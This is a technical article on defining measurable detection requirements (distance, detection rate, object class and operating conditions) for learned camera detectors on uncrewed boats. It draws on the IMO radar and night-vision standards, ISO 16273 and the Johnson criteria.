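# Defining a detection claim for a learned perception system: distance, detection rate, objects and operating conditions

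## What the claim "detects small vessels" leaves open

A detection claim is a statement that a perception system detects objects of a certain class. Developers make such claims in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property, such as safety, in a stated use. For a boat that steers itself by camera, one claim may simply be that the system "detects small vessels". This claim matters for safety because a boat with nobody aboard will not steer round a dinghy that its software has failed to report, but nobody could test the claim as it stands.

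Suppose an assessor tests the system at sea with two boats, a white 7 m cabin boat and a grey 4 m inflatable. She places each boat at 200 m and at 1,000 m, once in a flat calm and once in 1.5 m waves, which makes eight trials. The system reports the cabin boat at 200 m in the calm but misses the inflatable at 1,000 m in the waves. The developer and the assessor could then disagree about whether the claim is true, because its wording doesn't specify which boats, distances and conditions it covers. The other six trials are also open to dispute. For example, if the system reports the inflatable at 200 m in seven out of ten camera images, the assessor can't tell whether that counts as a detection, because the claim includes no required detection rate. She needs to replace the claim with a detection specification, which is a set of measurable requirements on distance, detection rate, objects and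 conditions.

### The look-out duty

The claim matters because Rule 5 of the international collision regulations (COLREG) requires every vessel to keep a look-out. According to the text reproduced in a risk alert from the marine insurer Steamship Mutual, a vessel must at all times keep "a proper look-out by sight and hearing", and by any other available means that suits the circumstances, to fully appraise the situation and the risk of collision. The duty applies in all conditions of visibility, and Rule 5 sets no distance or minimum vessel size for it.

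The international code on seafarers' training and watchkeeping is hardly more numerical. According to an archived page of the National Maritime Center, the American licensing office for mariners, the code lets the officer of the watch be the only look-out in daylight if the weather, visibility, traffic density and nearness of dangers have been fully taken into account and help is immediately available. Such rules work for people because a trained officer can judge at the time what a proper look-out requires. A camera and its software lack that judgement, so the people who build and approve them have to decide beforehand how well they must perform.

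The newest international rules leave that decision open too. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first code for ships that operate autonomously or under remote control. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026), the code took effect as a non-mandatory code on 1 July 2026 and covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, as Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports. Most uncrewed boats now at sea are far below 500 tons, and for them the resolution adopting the code only invites governments to apply it "as far as practicable".

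IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) has no separate look-out rule in its chapter on navigation. A ship under the code should comply with COLREG, so COLREG's look-out rule, Rule 5, still applies unchanged. Where software or a remote operator takes over the task of knowing what is around the ship, the navigation system should maintain "adequate situational awareness". IMO defines situational awareness as perception of the surroundings and the ship's own systems, comprehension of what they mean, and projection of how they will develop. The system should continuously monitor all information necessary for safe navigation. A separate chapter allows remote operators to keep the watch from shore if the watch is "appropriate and effective".

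The navigation chapter gives no figure for the distance at which the system must detect a vessel, the smallest vessel it must detect, or how often it may fail. This is deliberate, since the code is goal-based and technology-neutral. IMO is more specific about operating conditions. Each autonomous function should have an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it can operate as intended, and the design documents should describe limits such as the maximum wind speed and wave height. The system should also be able to detect whether it is within those limits. The developer still chooses the values, and has to use the assurance case to translate "adequate" into a number that someone can test.

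### Claims, evidence and concretion

In a report for Dstl, the British defence laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) of the safety consultancy Adelard describe how such a case is put together. A claim is an assertion about a property of the system or of one of its parts. Evidence is factual material, such as a test report, and the argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. The claims people most want to make, such as that a system is adequately safe, are usually too vague for evidence to support or refute directly. The writer therefore breaks them into sub-claims, and keeps dividing those until evidence can directly support or refute each of the lowest ones. The claim "the boat avoids collisions" might break down into sub-claims that the boat detects other vessels, predicts their movement correctly and turns in time.

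Splitting a claim into parts is one of five moves in the notation that Bloomfield and colleagues use. The move that matters most for "detects small vessels" is concretion, which gives some aspect of a claim a more precise definition. A shipyard performs a concretion when it advertises a fast ferry and then commits in the contract to 35 knots, fully loaded, in waves under a metre. A buyer can check this with a stopwatch and a wave buoy, but it may be the wrong measure if the buyer cared about speed in winter. Each move in the notation therefore comes with a side claim that justifies replacing the old claim with the new one. The section "Whether meeting the specification establishes the claim" discusses whether a detection specification can be justified in this way. The notation also includes reasons for doubt, called defeaters, such as testing that covered too few situations.

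Bloomfield and colleagues argue that requirements for object recognition are hard to make unambiguous and verifiable, two qualities of a good requirement. The range of possible inputs is too large to describe formally, and developers tend to resort to phrases like "detection and classification of objects in air space". Even a well-written requirement may be impossible to prove with complete certainty for a system that has learned its behaviour. They advise defining a threshold of acceptability as clearly as possible and fully justifying any shortfall.

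The set of all images that a camera might record of a small boat is hard to describe, but the boat's length, its distance and the height of the waves are ordinary, measurable quantities. A specification can state these exactly without describing the pixels, and leave the variation in images to testing.

### What a learned detector reports

The perception systems in question are learned detectors, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Adel, Bilson and colleagues (2024) explain the difference in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology*, written from the standpoint of the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. A conventional algorithm, such as one that sorts a list, solves its task directly, whereas a machine learning algorithm processes data to produce a model, which then does the task. No line of code in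 such a detector states what a small vessel is, so an assessor who wants to know whether a grey inflatable counts as one has to rely on trials and on records of the training data.

A typical detector takes in one camera image and returns boxes, each around something that may be an object and each with a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means that the model's output more strongly favours an object being there, but the score can't be treated as the probability that the object exists without further work. The developer sets a confidence threshold, and the system reports only the boxes that score above it. Suppose the inflatable in the waves scores 0.42 and a breaking crest beside it scores 0.35. With the threshold at 0.5, the system reports nothing. At 0.4 it reports the boat, and at 0.3 it also reports the crest as a vessel, which is a false alarm. The detector itself is the same at all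 three settings. Because a developer can raise almost any detection rate by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms, a detection rate is not very informative unless the threshold and the false alarms are reported with it.

The verb "detects" also covers several tasks that engineers treat separately. In the narrow sense, detection means reporting that an object is there. Localisation gives its position, in the image or on the water. Classification assigns it to a category such as boat, buoy or debris. Tracking links reports of the same object from one image to the next, so that the system can estimate its course and speed. A system can do well on one task and badly on another. If it mistakes a fishing boat for a buoy, it has detected the boat but misclassified it, and the route-planning software may then treat the boat as stationary. Someone who reads "detects small vessels"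 cannot tell whether this counts as a success.

### What to perceive, and how well

A specification therefore has to state both what the system must perceive and how well it must perceive it. Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, separate these for road vehicles into a concept specification and a performance specification. The concept specification defines a pedestrian, for example, as a person within a road who is neither riding nor inside a vehicle. It also covers the pedestrian's position, movement and activity, and factors that may make the person harder to perceive, such as poor light, unusual clothing or an obstacle in between. The performance specification sets a detection range that depends on the scenario, together with bounds on uncertainty and timing. Czarnecki and Salay derive both specifications from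 a hazard analysis, which assesses the risk of a crash resulting from a wrong perception.

The two parts are harder to separate in practice than in theory, because a loosely defined concept makes the measurement of performance less reliable. Czarnecki and Salay explain that if the definition allows different readings, developers are unsure which scenes belong in the training and test data, and the people who label the images will disagree with each other. A rowing boat surely counts as a small vessel, but some labellers will include a kayak or a paddleboard and others will not, and some will label an upturned hull with two people clinging to it as a vessel and others as debris. A detection rate of 90% on such labels depends partly on how the labellers read the definition. Czarnecki and Salay's short position paper has no worked specification or numbers, but its division between concept and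 performance is useful here.

### Two published claims with parts missing

Published claims with gaps are easy to find. CVEDIA's *Ship Detector* is a commercial product that works on visible light from cameras aboard ship, and the vendor offers it for autonomous ships among other uses. The specification gives the range as "up to 2000 meters" and the conditions as dawn to dusk in Douglas sea states 0 to 7. The Douglas scale grades the sea by wave height, and state 7 means waves of 6 to 9 m. CVEDIA commits to more than many vendors would on a product page, and it at least addresses distance and conditions, two of the assessor's difficulties.

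CVEDIA does not give the detection rate, the false alarm rate or the size of the vessel. Without a detection rate, "up to 2000 meters" could describe a detector that found one ship, once, at that distance. Adel and colleagues insist that a measurement is incomplete without a statement of its uncertainty, and a range without a rate is incomplete in much the same way. The missing size is just as serious, because the product covers tankers, cargo ships and fishing boats. Seen side-on at the same distance, a 300 m tanker is sixty times as wide in the image as a 5 m boat. The 2,000 m range is unlikely to hold for both, especially in sea state 7, where the waves are higher than the small boat is long. CVEDIA also claims that synthetic training data makes the product more robust in uncommon weather and wave patterns, but it does not name the detector it compares itself with or the test it used.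 These omissions do not show that the product is poor, but a buyer who copied the specification into an assurance case would have no claim about small vessels to test.

Safety engineers leave different gaps. Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025), in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, describe a hypothetical collision avoidance system in which a neural network interprets camera images and radar serves as a second source. They require the network to "correctly identify diverse object types, unpredictable behaviours, and variable weather and sea states". The acceptance criteria for this requirement concern the amount of data, whether it covers the object classes, weather, places and backgrounds, and whether independent annotators have labelled it consistently. A developer could meet all of these criteria with a detector that misses half the boats in front of it, because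 none sets a distance or a detection rate. However, Barker and colleagues fill in only one of several properties, as an illustration, and leave the full set outside the scope of their paper. CVEDIA's specification would benefit from the explicit object definitions they ask for.

The vendor thus gives numbers without defining the object they apply to, and the engineers specify which objects they want detected but give no numbers. Both omissions are avoidable, since the standards for marine radar and night-vision equipment, which are older and simpler technologies, define both the target and the distance.

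### Four questions and an example

A specification that could replace "detects small vessels" has to answer four questions:

1. How far away must the vessel be, at the least, when the system confirms it?
2. How often must the system succeed, counted in what way, and with how many false alarms?
3. Which vessels count, by size, shape and colour?
4. In what weather, waves and light does all this hold?

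The answers depend on one another, as the example of the tanker and the small boat showed, but each can first be worked out separately. In an invented example with illustrative numbers, an uncrewed boat travels at 20 knots with one forward camera, whose image is 3,840 pixels wide and spans 60 degrees. A 5 m open boat comes towards it at 15 knots, and the uncrewed boat must detect it and keep clear. Head-on, the two close at 35 knots, or about 18 m per second, so a first report at 1,000 m leaves about 56 seconds before they meet, and a first report at 200 m leaves about 11 seconds. The only statement about detection in the developer's assurance case so far is that the system detects small vessels.

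## How radar and night-vision standards define detection of a small target

Engineers faced the same problem with marine radar decades before anyone trained a neural network on images of boats. A radar sends out pulses of radio waves from a rotating antenna and displays the echoes. Regulators needed a definition of detection that a laboratory could test radars against, and their first attempt only partly succeeded.

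IMO's older radar standard required equipment to give "a clear indication" of a small vessel 10 m long at 3 nautical miles (5.6 km), with the antenna 15 m above the sea and no clutter (unwanted echoes from waves and rain). Inspectors had to judge what counted as clear, so one might pass a radar that showed the boat on every other turn of the antenna, and another might fail it. Length also defined the vessel poorly, because a steel workboat and a glass-fibre yacht of the same length return very different echoes. The standard defined a navigation buoy more precisely, with an effective echoing area of about 10 square metres, but required the radar to detect it at only 2 nautical miles.

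### Eight scans in ten

IMO's *Adoption of the Revised Performance Standards for Radar Equipment* (2004), resolution MSC.192(79), replaced the phrase with numbers for radars installed from 1 July 2008. A 10 m vessel with no radar reflector must now show at 3.4 nautical miles (6.3 km) in X-band, at about 9 GHz, and at 3.0 nautical miles (5.6 km) in S-band, at about 3 GHz. These distances are close to the old one. The bigger change is that IMO now defines a detection as the target showing in at least 8 out of 10 scans "or equivalent", with a false alarm probability of 1 in 10,000.

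A scan is one turn of the antenna. At 20 turns a minute, the slowest rate the older standard allowed, ten scans take half a minute, and the radar may fail to detect the boat in two of them. A missed detection does little harm when the next scan comes three seconds later.

The false alarm figure stops a manufacturer from reaching eight in ten simply by turning up the sensitivity. A radar, like a learned detector, has a threshold, and random electrical noise sometimes exceeds it. IMO does not say what the probability is counted over, but radar engineers usually count it per resolution cell, the smallest patch of sea the radar can distinguish from its neighbours. If each cell is 30 m deep and 1 degree wide, a circle with a radius of 6 nautical miles holds about 133,000 cells, so a probability of 1 in 10,000 produces about 13 false spots on the screen in every turn of the antenna. A navigator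 can tolerate these because noise appears in new places each turn, while a boat stays roughly where it was. If the noise in each turn is independent, the chance that it fills one given cell in eight turns out of ten is about 4.5 × 10⁻³¹.

IMO also fixes the test conditions. The antenna is the smallest one supplied with the system and stands 15 m above the sea. There is no rain, sea clutter or evaporation duct, which is a layer of humid air that can bend radio waves along the surface and lengthen the range. A manufacturer therefore can't qualify a radar by testing it with a larger antenna or on a day when a duct lengthens its range. The antenna height would matter to the uncrewed boat in the invented example, whose mast might be 3 m high. A radar that met the standard could have a much shorter range on that boat, and IMO requires the user manual to state any loss caused by antenna height.

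### Radar cross-section

The 2004 IMO standard specifies its small vessel by physical values, with a height of 2 m above the sea and a radar cross-section of 2.5 square metres in X-band and 1.4 square metres in S-band.

Radar cross-section measures how strongly an object sends radio waves back to the radar. Engineers express it as an area. They imagine a surface that catches the passing wave and scatters it equally in all directions, and ask how large it would have to be to give the same echo as the real object. The answer may be far from the size of the object's outline. A flat steel side can throw nearly all of the wave off at an angle, like a tilted mirror. Three metal plates that meet at right angles, known as a corner reflector, send it back the way it came. For triangular plates the textbook formula is

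σ = 4πa⁴ / 3λ²

where σ is the cross-section, a the length of the edges where the plates meet, and λ the wavelength. Edges of only 22 cm give 10 square metres in X-band. In S-band, where the wavelength is about three times as long, the same reflector gives about 1 square metre. IMO assigns exactly these two values to the corner reflector on its buoy.

One number can stand for a boat because of the radar equation. In free space, the power of the received echo is

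P_r = P_t G² λ² σ / ((4π)³ R⁴)

where P_t is the transmitted power, G the gain of the antenna (how tightly it concentrates the beam) and R the distance. Apart from the distance, only σ depends on the target. Two objects with the same cross-section at the same distance return equally strong echoes, whatever they are made of. The fourth power also means that a target needs sixteen times the cross-section to show at twice the distance.

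IMO requires these minimum ranges for small targets in clear conditions:

| Target | Height above sea (m) | Cross-section, X-band / S-band (m²) | Minimum range, X-band / S-band (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vessel with standard radar reflector | 4.0 | 7.5 / 0.5 | 5.0 / 3.7 |
| Buoy with corner reflector | 3.5 | 10 / 1.0 | 4.9 / 3.6 |
| Typical navigation buoy | 3.5 | 5.0 / 0.5 | 4.6 / 3.0 |
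| 10 m vessel, no reflector | 2.0 | 2.5 / 1.4 | 3.4 / 3.0 |
| Typical channel marker | 1.0 | 1.0 / 0.1 | 2.0 / 1.0 |

A target's height also affects detection, because the direct radar wave interferes with the wave reflected off the sea, and for a low target the two largely cancel. In S-band, the vessel with a reflector has a smaller cross-section than the one without, 0.5 square metres against 1.4, but it is twice as high, and IMO requires radars to detect it at a longer range. The same interference can weaken or strengthen an echo as the target comes closer. The 3.4 nautical mile requirement therefore applies to first detection, and a radar can meet it and still lose the boat for a while at closer range.

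### Rain and waves in the radar standard

All these ranges apply in clear conditions. IMO sets no minimum range for a small vessel in rain or waves, but it requires the user manual to state clearly how much detection degrades from the clear-weather figures in light rain (4 mm per hour), heavy rain (16 mm per hour), sea state 2 (waves of up to 0.5 m), sea state 5 (waves of 2.5 to 4 m), and a combination of these. Measurements of this loss must use a benchmark target that a separate test standard specifies.

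The older standard required a clear indication of a standard reflector up to 3.5 nautical miles even with sea clutter, but it did not specify how much clutter, so a manufacturer could in principle have passed in nearly calm water. The 2004 standard gives buyers figures for named conditions but sets no minimum. IMO does ask for the best detection that the physics of propagation allows, but a radar that lost the 10 m vessel altogether in sea state 5 would still satisfy the disclosure rule if its manual included this. The disclosure is useful to an assurance case because the developer can use the stated loss to work out in which seas the boat must slow down or stay in harbour. The developer cannot do this with CVEDIA's single range for sea states 0 to 7.

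### A black metal target in starlight

Radar can easily miss a floating log or a half-sunk container, which may return hardly any echo. IMO's safety code for high-speed craft, such as fast catamaran ferries, therefore also requires night-vision equipment, which shows a live picture in which the navigator looks for objects. IMO's *Performance standards for night vision equipment for high-speed craft* (resolution MSC.94(72)) specifies that the equipment should detect a standard test target at a distance of at least 600 m with a probability of at least 90%. IMO does not explain the details of the test, but most of them have a fairly clear physical purpose.

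The target is made of black metal. At least half of it is under water, and a face 1.5 m long and 0.5 m high shows above the surface. It represents small unlit boats, floating logs, oil drums, containers, buoys, ice, hazardous waves and whales. An earlier draft, *Performance Standards for Night Vision Enhancement Equipment for High Speed Craft*, allowed several targets and included shorelines and navigational marks in its list. The final version uses one low, dark object, which gives priority to the hazards that are hardest to see. Black metal reflects little of the faint light at night, so a device that amplifies light has little to amplify. The long face is at right angles to the line of sight, because the same object seen end-on might show only a fraction of its area. National authorities may use other, smaller targets to suit local conditions, which can only make the test harder.

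A ferry travelling at 35 knots reaches an object 600 m away in about 33 seconds. IMO requires detection at this distance with a field of view at least 20 degrees wide and 12 degrees high. Otherwise, a manufacturer could pass by zooming in on the target, even if the picture was then too narrow for keeping watch.

Before the trial, the target has to spend at least 24 hours in the sea. A thermal camera forms its picture from differences in heat radiation, so a metal box warmed by the sun on a quay would be too easy to see. After soaking, the metal is close to the temperature of the sea, and the camera has to detect a small difference, as it would with a drifting log. The trial also requires mean starlight without clouds or moon, which standardizes the conditions for equipment that amplifies light. Moonlight would make the target much easier to see and cloud would dim the stars, so without this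 requirement two laboratories could test the same device and get different results.

Another draft from the same period specified the physical quantities themselves. It limited the contrast between target and surroundings to 0.25, the temperature difference to 1 kelvin and the light to 0.0001 lux, and it set the visibility at 1,000 m. It also equated a 90% probability with resolving 1.7 line pairs (pairs of one dark and one light stripe) across the target. A laboratory can control these values closely, but a crew at sea can more easily soak a target and wait for a starry night. Japanese experts objected even to that, because waiting for a cloudless, moonless night might delay a ship's delivery, and proposed "under normal condition" instead. IMO kept the starlight requirement, which was sensible because "normal condition" had no clear meaning.

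The final IMO text requires the equipment to meet its requirements while the craft rolls and pitches by up to 10 degrees, but it sets no sea state, visibility or limit on false alarms. Waves of 1 m will hide a target half a metre high part of the time, and search-and-rescue planners have their own detection tables for this effect (see "Weather, waves and light"). IMO also does not say whether the 90% refers to glances at the screen, minutes of watching or whole approaches.

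### A human observer in the ISO test

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) turned IMO's requirements into a test. Before a meeting in April 1999, Buntrock, the secretary of the ISO project team, listed what the clause on sea trials had to define: the target's design, measurements, colour and temperature, the environment, how the target must be detected, and any corrections to the result. Buntrock wanted to run as many tests as possible in laboratories, and argued that only reproducible tests would be accepted worldwide.

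ISO's *Ships and marine technology* (2003), the first edition of ISO 16273, repeated IMO's target, distance and probability word for word and added laboratory tests and sea trials. ISO expected to revise the requirements and tests soon, once it had more data on real night-vision systems. The second edition, ISO's *Ships and marine technology* (2020), has separate laboratory tests for thermal cameras and for image intensifiers, which amplify light. It also includes a calculation for predicting range and a way to measure the smallest temperature difference a viewer can see through a thermal camera. A laboratory can repeat this measurement at any time of year. The sea trial then checks the whole system with a person watching the screen.

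The sea trial depends heavily on the human observer. Schmid, Portier and Herrmann (2024), in *Report of the Market Survey of Maritime Electro-Optical Sensors and AI Assistance*, published by Germany's maritime agency, the BSH, summarise the ISO criterion as requiring that a human observer be able to detect the specified target nine times out of ten under voyage conditions. They also describe a trial under the ISO procedure in the German Bight, in the North Sea off Germany's coast. Even an observer who concentrated on the screen without a break found the object, a buoy, difficult to make out.

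This is unsurprising given how small the target can appear on the display. IMO allows a display picture as small as 180 mm diagonally. If it shows a field of 20 by 12 degrees, the standard target at 600 m appears about 1.1 mm wide and 0.4 mm high. An alert observer who knows that a test is under way may find it nine times out of ten. The same person may well do worse four hours into a night watch, and Schmid and colleagues mention fatigue and the constant concentration the work demands.

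ISO began a periodic review of the standard's 2020 edition in July 2025 and by December had decided to revise it (stage 90.92).

### Why a reference target can stand for a boat

A reference target is a standard object that represents a class of real ones in tests. A corner reflector is useful as a reference target for boats only if a result obtained with it also holds for boats. In an assurance case, a side claim must justify this step from reflector to boat.

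Physics provides most of the justification for applying the results of a radar trial with one reflector to many untested boats. The strength of the echo depends on the target's radar cross-section and height, on the distance and on the radar. A developer can measure the cross-section of any boat and compare it with the reference value of 2.5 square metres to determine whether the boat is easier or harder to detect. A 5 m open boat with a cross-section of 0.5 square metres would be harder to detect, and the radar equation gives a first estimate of how much range is lost.

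IMO acknowledges that the justification has limits. It treats reflectors as point targets but vessels as complex targets, whose echo comes from many surfaces. As a boat turns and rolls, these partial echoes add up or cancel, so its radar cross-section varies widely. IMO also warns that the target's speed, aspect, material and structure can all lengthen or shorten the detection range. The figure of 2.5 square metres is an agreed value for a varied class, and a particular wooden boat may fall well below it. But these complications affect the result through quantities that engineers know how to measure.

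With night-vision equipment, too, how well an object shows on the screen depends mainly on a few properties, namely its apparent size and its contrast with the sea in brightness or temperature. A human observer then interprets the image. Someone who can pick out a black box in starlight will probably notice a log or a dinghy of the same size and contrast, even if they have never seen that particular log before. The observer can also usually tell a breaking crest from a hull, which may be why IMO set no limit on false alarms.

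If software replaces the observer, the test loses this unstated part. A learned detector might respond differently to two boats of the same size and contrast, so a reference target may not represent both (see "Which vessels count: size, shape and colour").

### Cameras with AI and the German survey

The BSH has considered whether the night-vision standard, ISO 16273, could cover such software. The standard contains nothing about machine learning, and camera systems that use machine learning are currently unregulated. In 2023 the BSH commissioned or carried out a study of 26 camera systems for navigation, and Schmid and colleagues report that 15 already included AI-based object detection. Twenty-five used a daylight colour camera and eleven used night vision. Schmid and colleagues found no independent comparisons of the products on the market, so the study relied mostly on the manufacturers'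 public descriptions, which the BSH team warns may be biased and incomplete.

Schmid and colleagues tested automatic detection at sea in autumn 2023 and spring 2024 and concluded that it would help the crews of commercial vessels, especially at night. They based this on observations aboard and a few example images, which are weaker evidence than a count of hits and misses, and they concede that classification is not yet reliable. They also saw waves, rain and spray hide or weaken the small light on a man-overboard device, which might be visible for only a split second. A half-submerged container poses the same difficulty and has no light to help a detector find it.

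Schmid and colleagues mainly propose reviewing ISO 16273 to include daylight cameras and AI-based detection as options, which would keep separate groups of experts from writing parallel standards. They also want a common minimum set of object classes, such as "buoy", "sail boat", "vessel" and "obstacle", and a validation dataset that approving authorities keep private. A developer who has the test images can train on them, and the detector may then score well on those images without being any better at sea. Radar tests have no real need for such secrecy, because a manufacturer who knows the size of the test reflector can get a stronger echo from it only by building a better radar.

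The proposal's weaker part is its measure of performance. Schmid and colleagues suggest that IMO and ISO consider mean average precision (mAP), which computer-vision researchers commonly use to compare detectors. Precision is the share of reported objects that are correct. In their example, a model that reports three vessels, two of them correctly, has a precision of about 66%. Recall is the share of real objects that the model finds. Average precision summarises precision for one class of object over the whole range of recall, as the confidence threshold varies, and mAP is the mean over all classes. The calculation also needs a rule for how closely a reported box must match the labelled one. This rule usually uses intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

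Schmid and colleagues list five well-known detector designs with mAP scores between 36.4 and 51.4 on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Readers can use these scores to compare the designs on the same pictures, but they can't convert 51.4 into a probability of detecting a dinghy at 600 m. mAP is an average over many thresholds, whereas a detector on a boat runs at one. It also doesn't show how detection changes with distance, unless someone calculates it separately for objects at each distance. Schmid and colleagues leave the acceptable level of mAP or IoU for IMO and its experts to discuss later. Whatever level they choose, a developer could reach it by improving the detection of large ships close by, while the system still missed the small, dark object for which IMO wrote the night-vision standard.

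## Distance: how far away the vessel must be detected

A "detection range" on a data sheet can refer to three different distances. The required range is the distance by which the system must have confirmed an object for the boat to avoid it safely. It depends on the speeds involved and on how quickly the boat can react and turn, not on the camera. The resolving range is the greatest distance at which the object covers enough pixels to show up in the image. The reliable range is the greatest distance at which the detector reports the object as often as specified. The boat is safe only if the reliable range is at least as long as the required range, but the resolving range is the easiest of the three to work out, and a manufacturer can quote it without testing at sea.

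### The range the manoeuvre requires

Two vessels on a collision course use up the distance between them at their closing speed. The required range is therefore

R = v × (t_c + t_d + t_m)

where v is the closing speed, t_c the time to confirm that the object is on a collision course, t_d the time to decide what to do and t_m the time to carry out the manoeuvre.

In the invented example, v is 35 knots, or 18 m per second. Suppose once the detector has confirmed an object is there, the software needs 10 seconds of position measurements to confirm the collision course, 5 seconds to choose a manoeuvre and 30 seconds to complete it. These steps take 45 seconds in total, and 18 m per second × 45 seconds = 810 m.

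The 30 seconds come from the geometry of the turn. The steering takes 5 seconds to have an effect. The boat then turns at 3 degrees per second for 10 seconds, which leaves it 30 degrees off its old course and about 26 m to one side. It then moves sideways at about 5 m per second, so after another 15 seconds it is just over 100 m clear of the open boat's path. The calculation assumes that the open boat keeps straight on, because the person steering it may not have noticed the other boat, even though COLREG requires two power-driven vessels that meet head-on to turn to starboard.

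Other assumptions give quite different answers:

| Situation | Closing speed (m/s) | Time needed (s) | Required range (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 18.0 | 45 | 810 |
| The open boat is drifting | 10.3 | 45 | 460 |
| The other boat does 30 knots | 25.7 | 45 | 1,160 |
| The uncrewed boat turns half as fast | 18.0 | 50 | 900 |
| Other traffic blocks the turn for 20 seconds | 18.0 | 65 | 1,170 |
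| The uncrewed boat slows to 10 knots | 12.9 | 65 | 840 |

As the last row shows, slowing to 10 knots slightly increases the required range if the boat still turns by 30 degrees. The closing speed is lower, but the boat needs 50 seconds instead of 30 to move 100 m sideways. Slowing down, the usual advice in poor visibility, helps if the boat also turns more sharply. At 10 knots, a 60-degree turn reduces the required range to about 670 m.

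A developer can cover all these cases with one longer range, or keep 810 m and restrict the boat's speed and the traffic it may enter. Either way, an assessor needs to see the assumptions next to the distance. If the owner later fits a smaller rudder, 810 m may no longer be enough, even with the same camera and software.

### Pixels on target

How large the open boat appears at 810 m depends on the camera's focal length, which engineers conveniently express in pixels. For an ideal lens, it follows from the width of the image and the angle that the image covers:

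f = (3,840 / 2) / tan(60° / 2) ≈ 3,325 pixels

By similar triangles, an object of width w at distance R then spans

p = f × w / R

pixels. The open boat is 5 m long, so side-on at 810 m it spans about 20 pixels. Bow-on, with a beam of 2 m, it spans about 8. If its hull stands 1 m above the water, it is about 4 pixels high. In an image nearly 4,000 pixels wide, that is a speck.

The head-on approach combines the highest closing speed with the smallest silhouette. If the open boat approaches at 45 degrees to the head-on line, still on a collision course, the closing speed drops to about 32 knots and the required range to about 750 m. The camera also sees part of the boat's side, about 4 m across, which spans more than twice as many pixels as the bow did. A developer who tests with boats passing side-on is therefore testing an easier case than the head-on approach that sets the required range.

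An open boat that crosses at right angles on a collision course stays about 37 degrees off the uncrewed boat's bow throughout its approach. The example's camera covers only 30 degrees on each side of the bow, so that boat would never enter its view. The 810 m requirement can therefore apply only to objects that approach within the camera's view, and the developer needs other cameras or radar to detect the rest.

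A camera's resolving range can far exceed the required range, as an example from the camera maker FLIR shows. According to FLIR's *Target Recognition and Classification*, detection means that something is visible on the monitor, and it might cover only one or two pixels. Recognition means that the viewer can tell it is a boat and not a small island or a marker, which could take as few as five or six pixels. If two pixels count as detection, the example camera detects the open boat bow-on at about 3,300 m and side-on at about 8,300 m. FLIR is open about its definition, and a person watching a thermal picture may well notice a two-pixel spot. But 3,300 m is four times the required range, and a buyer who saw only that number might assume that the camera had plenty of range to spare.

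### The Johnson criteria for human observers

In 1958, John Johnson, who worked on night vision for the American military, published what are now called the Johnson criteria, which are rules for how much detail a person needs to detect or identify a target in an image. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015), written for Sandia National Laboratories, traces their development. Johnson compared pictures of military targets with patterns of dark and light bars. For each task, he counted the line pairs, or cycles, that observers could just resolve across the target when half of them succeeded. The usual version of the criteria counts cycles across the target's smaller dimension.

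A digital camera needs at least two pixels to record one cycle. On that basis, the criteria give these distances for the open boat in the example, whose smaller dimension is its height of 1 m:

| Task | Cycles for 50% success | Fewest pixels | Distance in the example (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: something of interest is there | 1.0 ± 0.25 | 2 | 1,660 |
| Orientation: which way it faces | 1.4 ± 0.35 | 2.8 | 1,190 |
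| Recognition: its class, such as jeep or tank | 4.0 ± 0.8 | 8 | 420 |
| Identification: which member of the class | 6.4 ± 1.5 | 12.8 | 260 |

Half the observers failing is hardly good enough for collision avoidance. In 1974 Lawson and Johnson added a curve that relates the number of resolved cycles, N, to the probability of success given unlimited time:

P = (N/N₅₀)^E / (1 + (N/N₅₀)^E), with E = 2.7 + 0.7 (N/N₅₀)

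N₅₀ is the number of cycles for 50% success, as in the table. If N₅₀ is 1.0 for detection, the probability of detection at 1.7 cycles is 89%. One draft of IMO's night-vision standard equated 1.7 line pairs with 90%, a figure that probably came from this curve. At 810 m the open boat is 4.1 pixels high, or about 2 cycles, which gives a probability of 95% for detection but only about 11% for recognition. An attentive person would probably notice something there but have little idea what it was.

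The criteria have known weaknesses. Sjaardema and colleagues complain that people remember the simple rule of four pixels on target and forget its conditions. Johnson recognised that the numbers would change with the viewing angle and with how well the system preserved contrast, and he later noted that wide objects such as ships need different values from tanks. Other researchers found that the model overestimated performance when the picture was noisy. Observers' scores also vary widely, ranging from 50% to 97% in a 1969 experiment on recognising letters and digits.

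Later researchers therefore measured the values for boats directly. *Midwave infrared and visible sensor performance modeling* (2007) describes an experiment on identifying small craft, intended to help navies and coast guards design sensors. The experimenters removed fine detail from images of the craft to simulate a longer distance, then used observers' performance to calculate N₅₀ and V₅₀, the equivalent value in a newer model. These values are better evidence for a maritime system than values based on tanks. But they are for identification, the hardest of Johnson's four tasks, so a developer who needs only to know that something is in the way can't take the detection range from them.

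### Why a learned detector has no fixed pixel threshold

The Johnson criteria describe human observers, and no equivalent table exists for learned detectors in general. Adel and colleagues point out that the number of pixels a detector needs depends on its task, and give two examples from outside shipping. Software can sometimes locate objects only 5 pixels in size in satellite images with high confidence, while researchers have reported that identifying a face takes about 32 pixels. For the example camera, the open boat is 5 pixels wide bow-on at 1,330 m and 32 pixels wide at 210 m. The required distance of 810 m is between these two, so we can't tell from these figures alone whether the camera is good enough.

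Adel and colleagues apply the same principle to ships. At a fixed resolution, a system can detect a boat from farther away than it can identify the boat's type. They suggest that the requirements might ask for detection and coarse classes far away and finer classes close by. In the example, the system could be required to report "an object to avoid" at 810 m and "a small open boat, not a buoy" only at, say, 300 m. The uncrewed boat would then have to begin its manoeuvre before the system had identified the object, which is acceptable as long as the same turn would work for a boat or a buoy.

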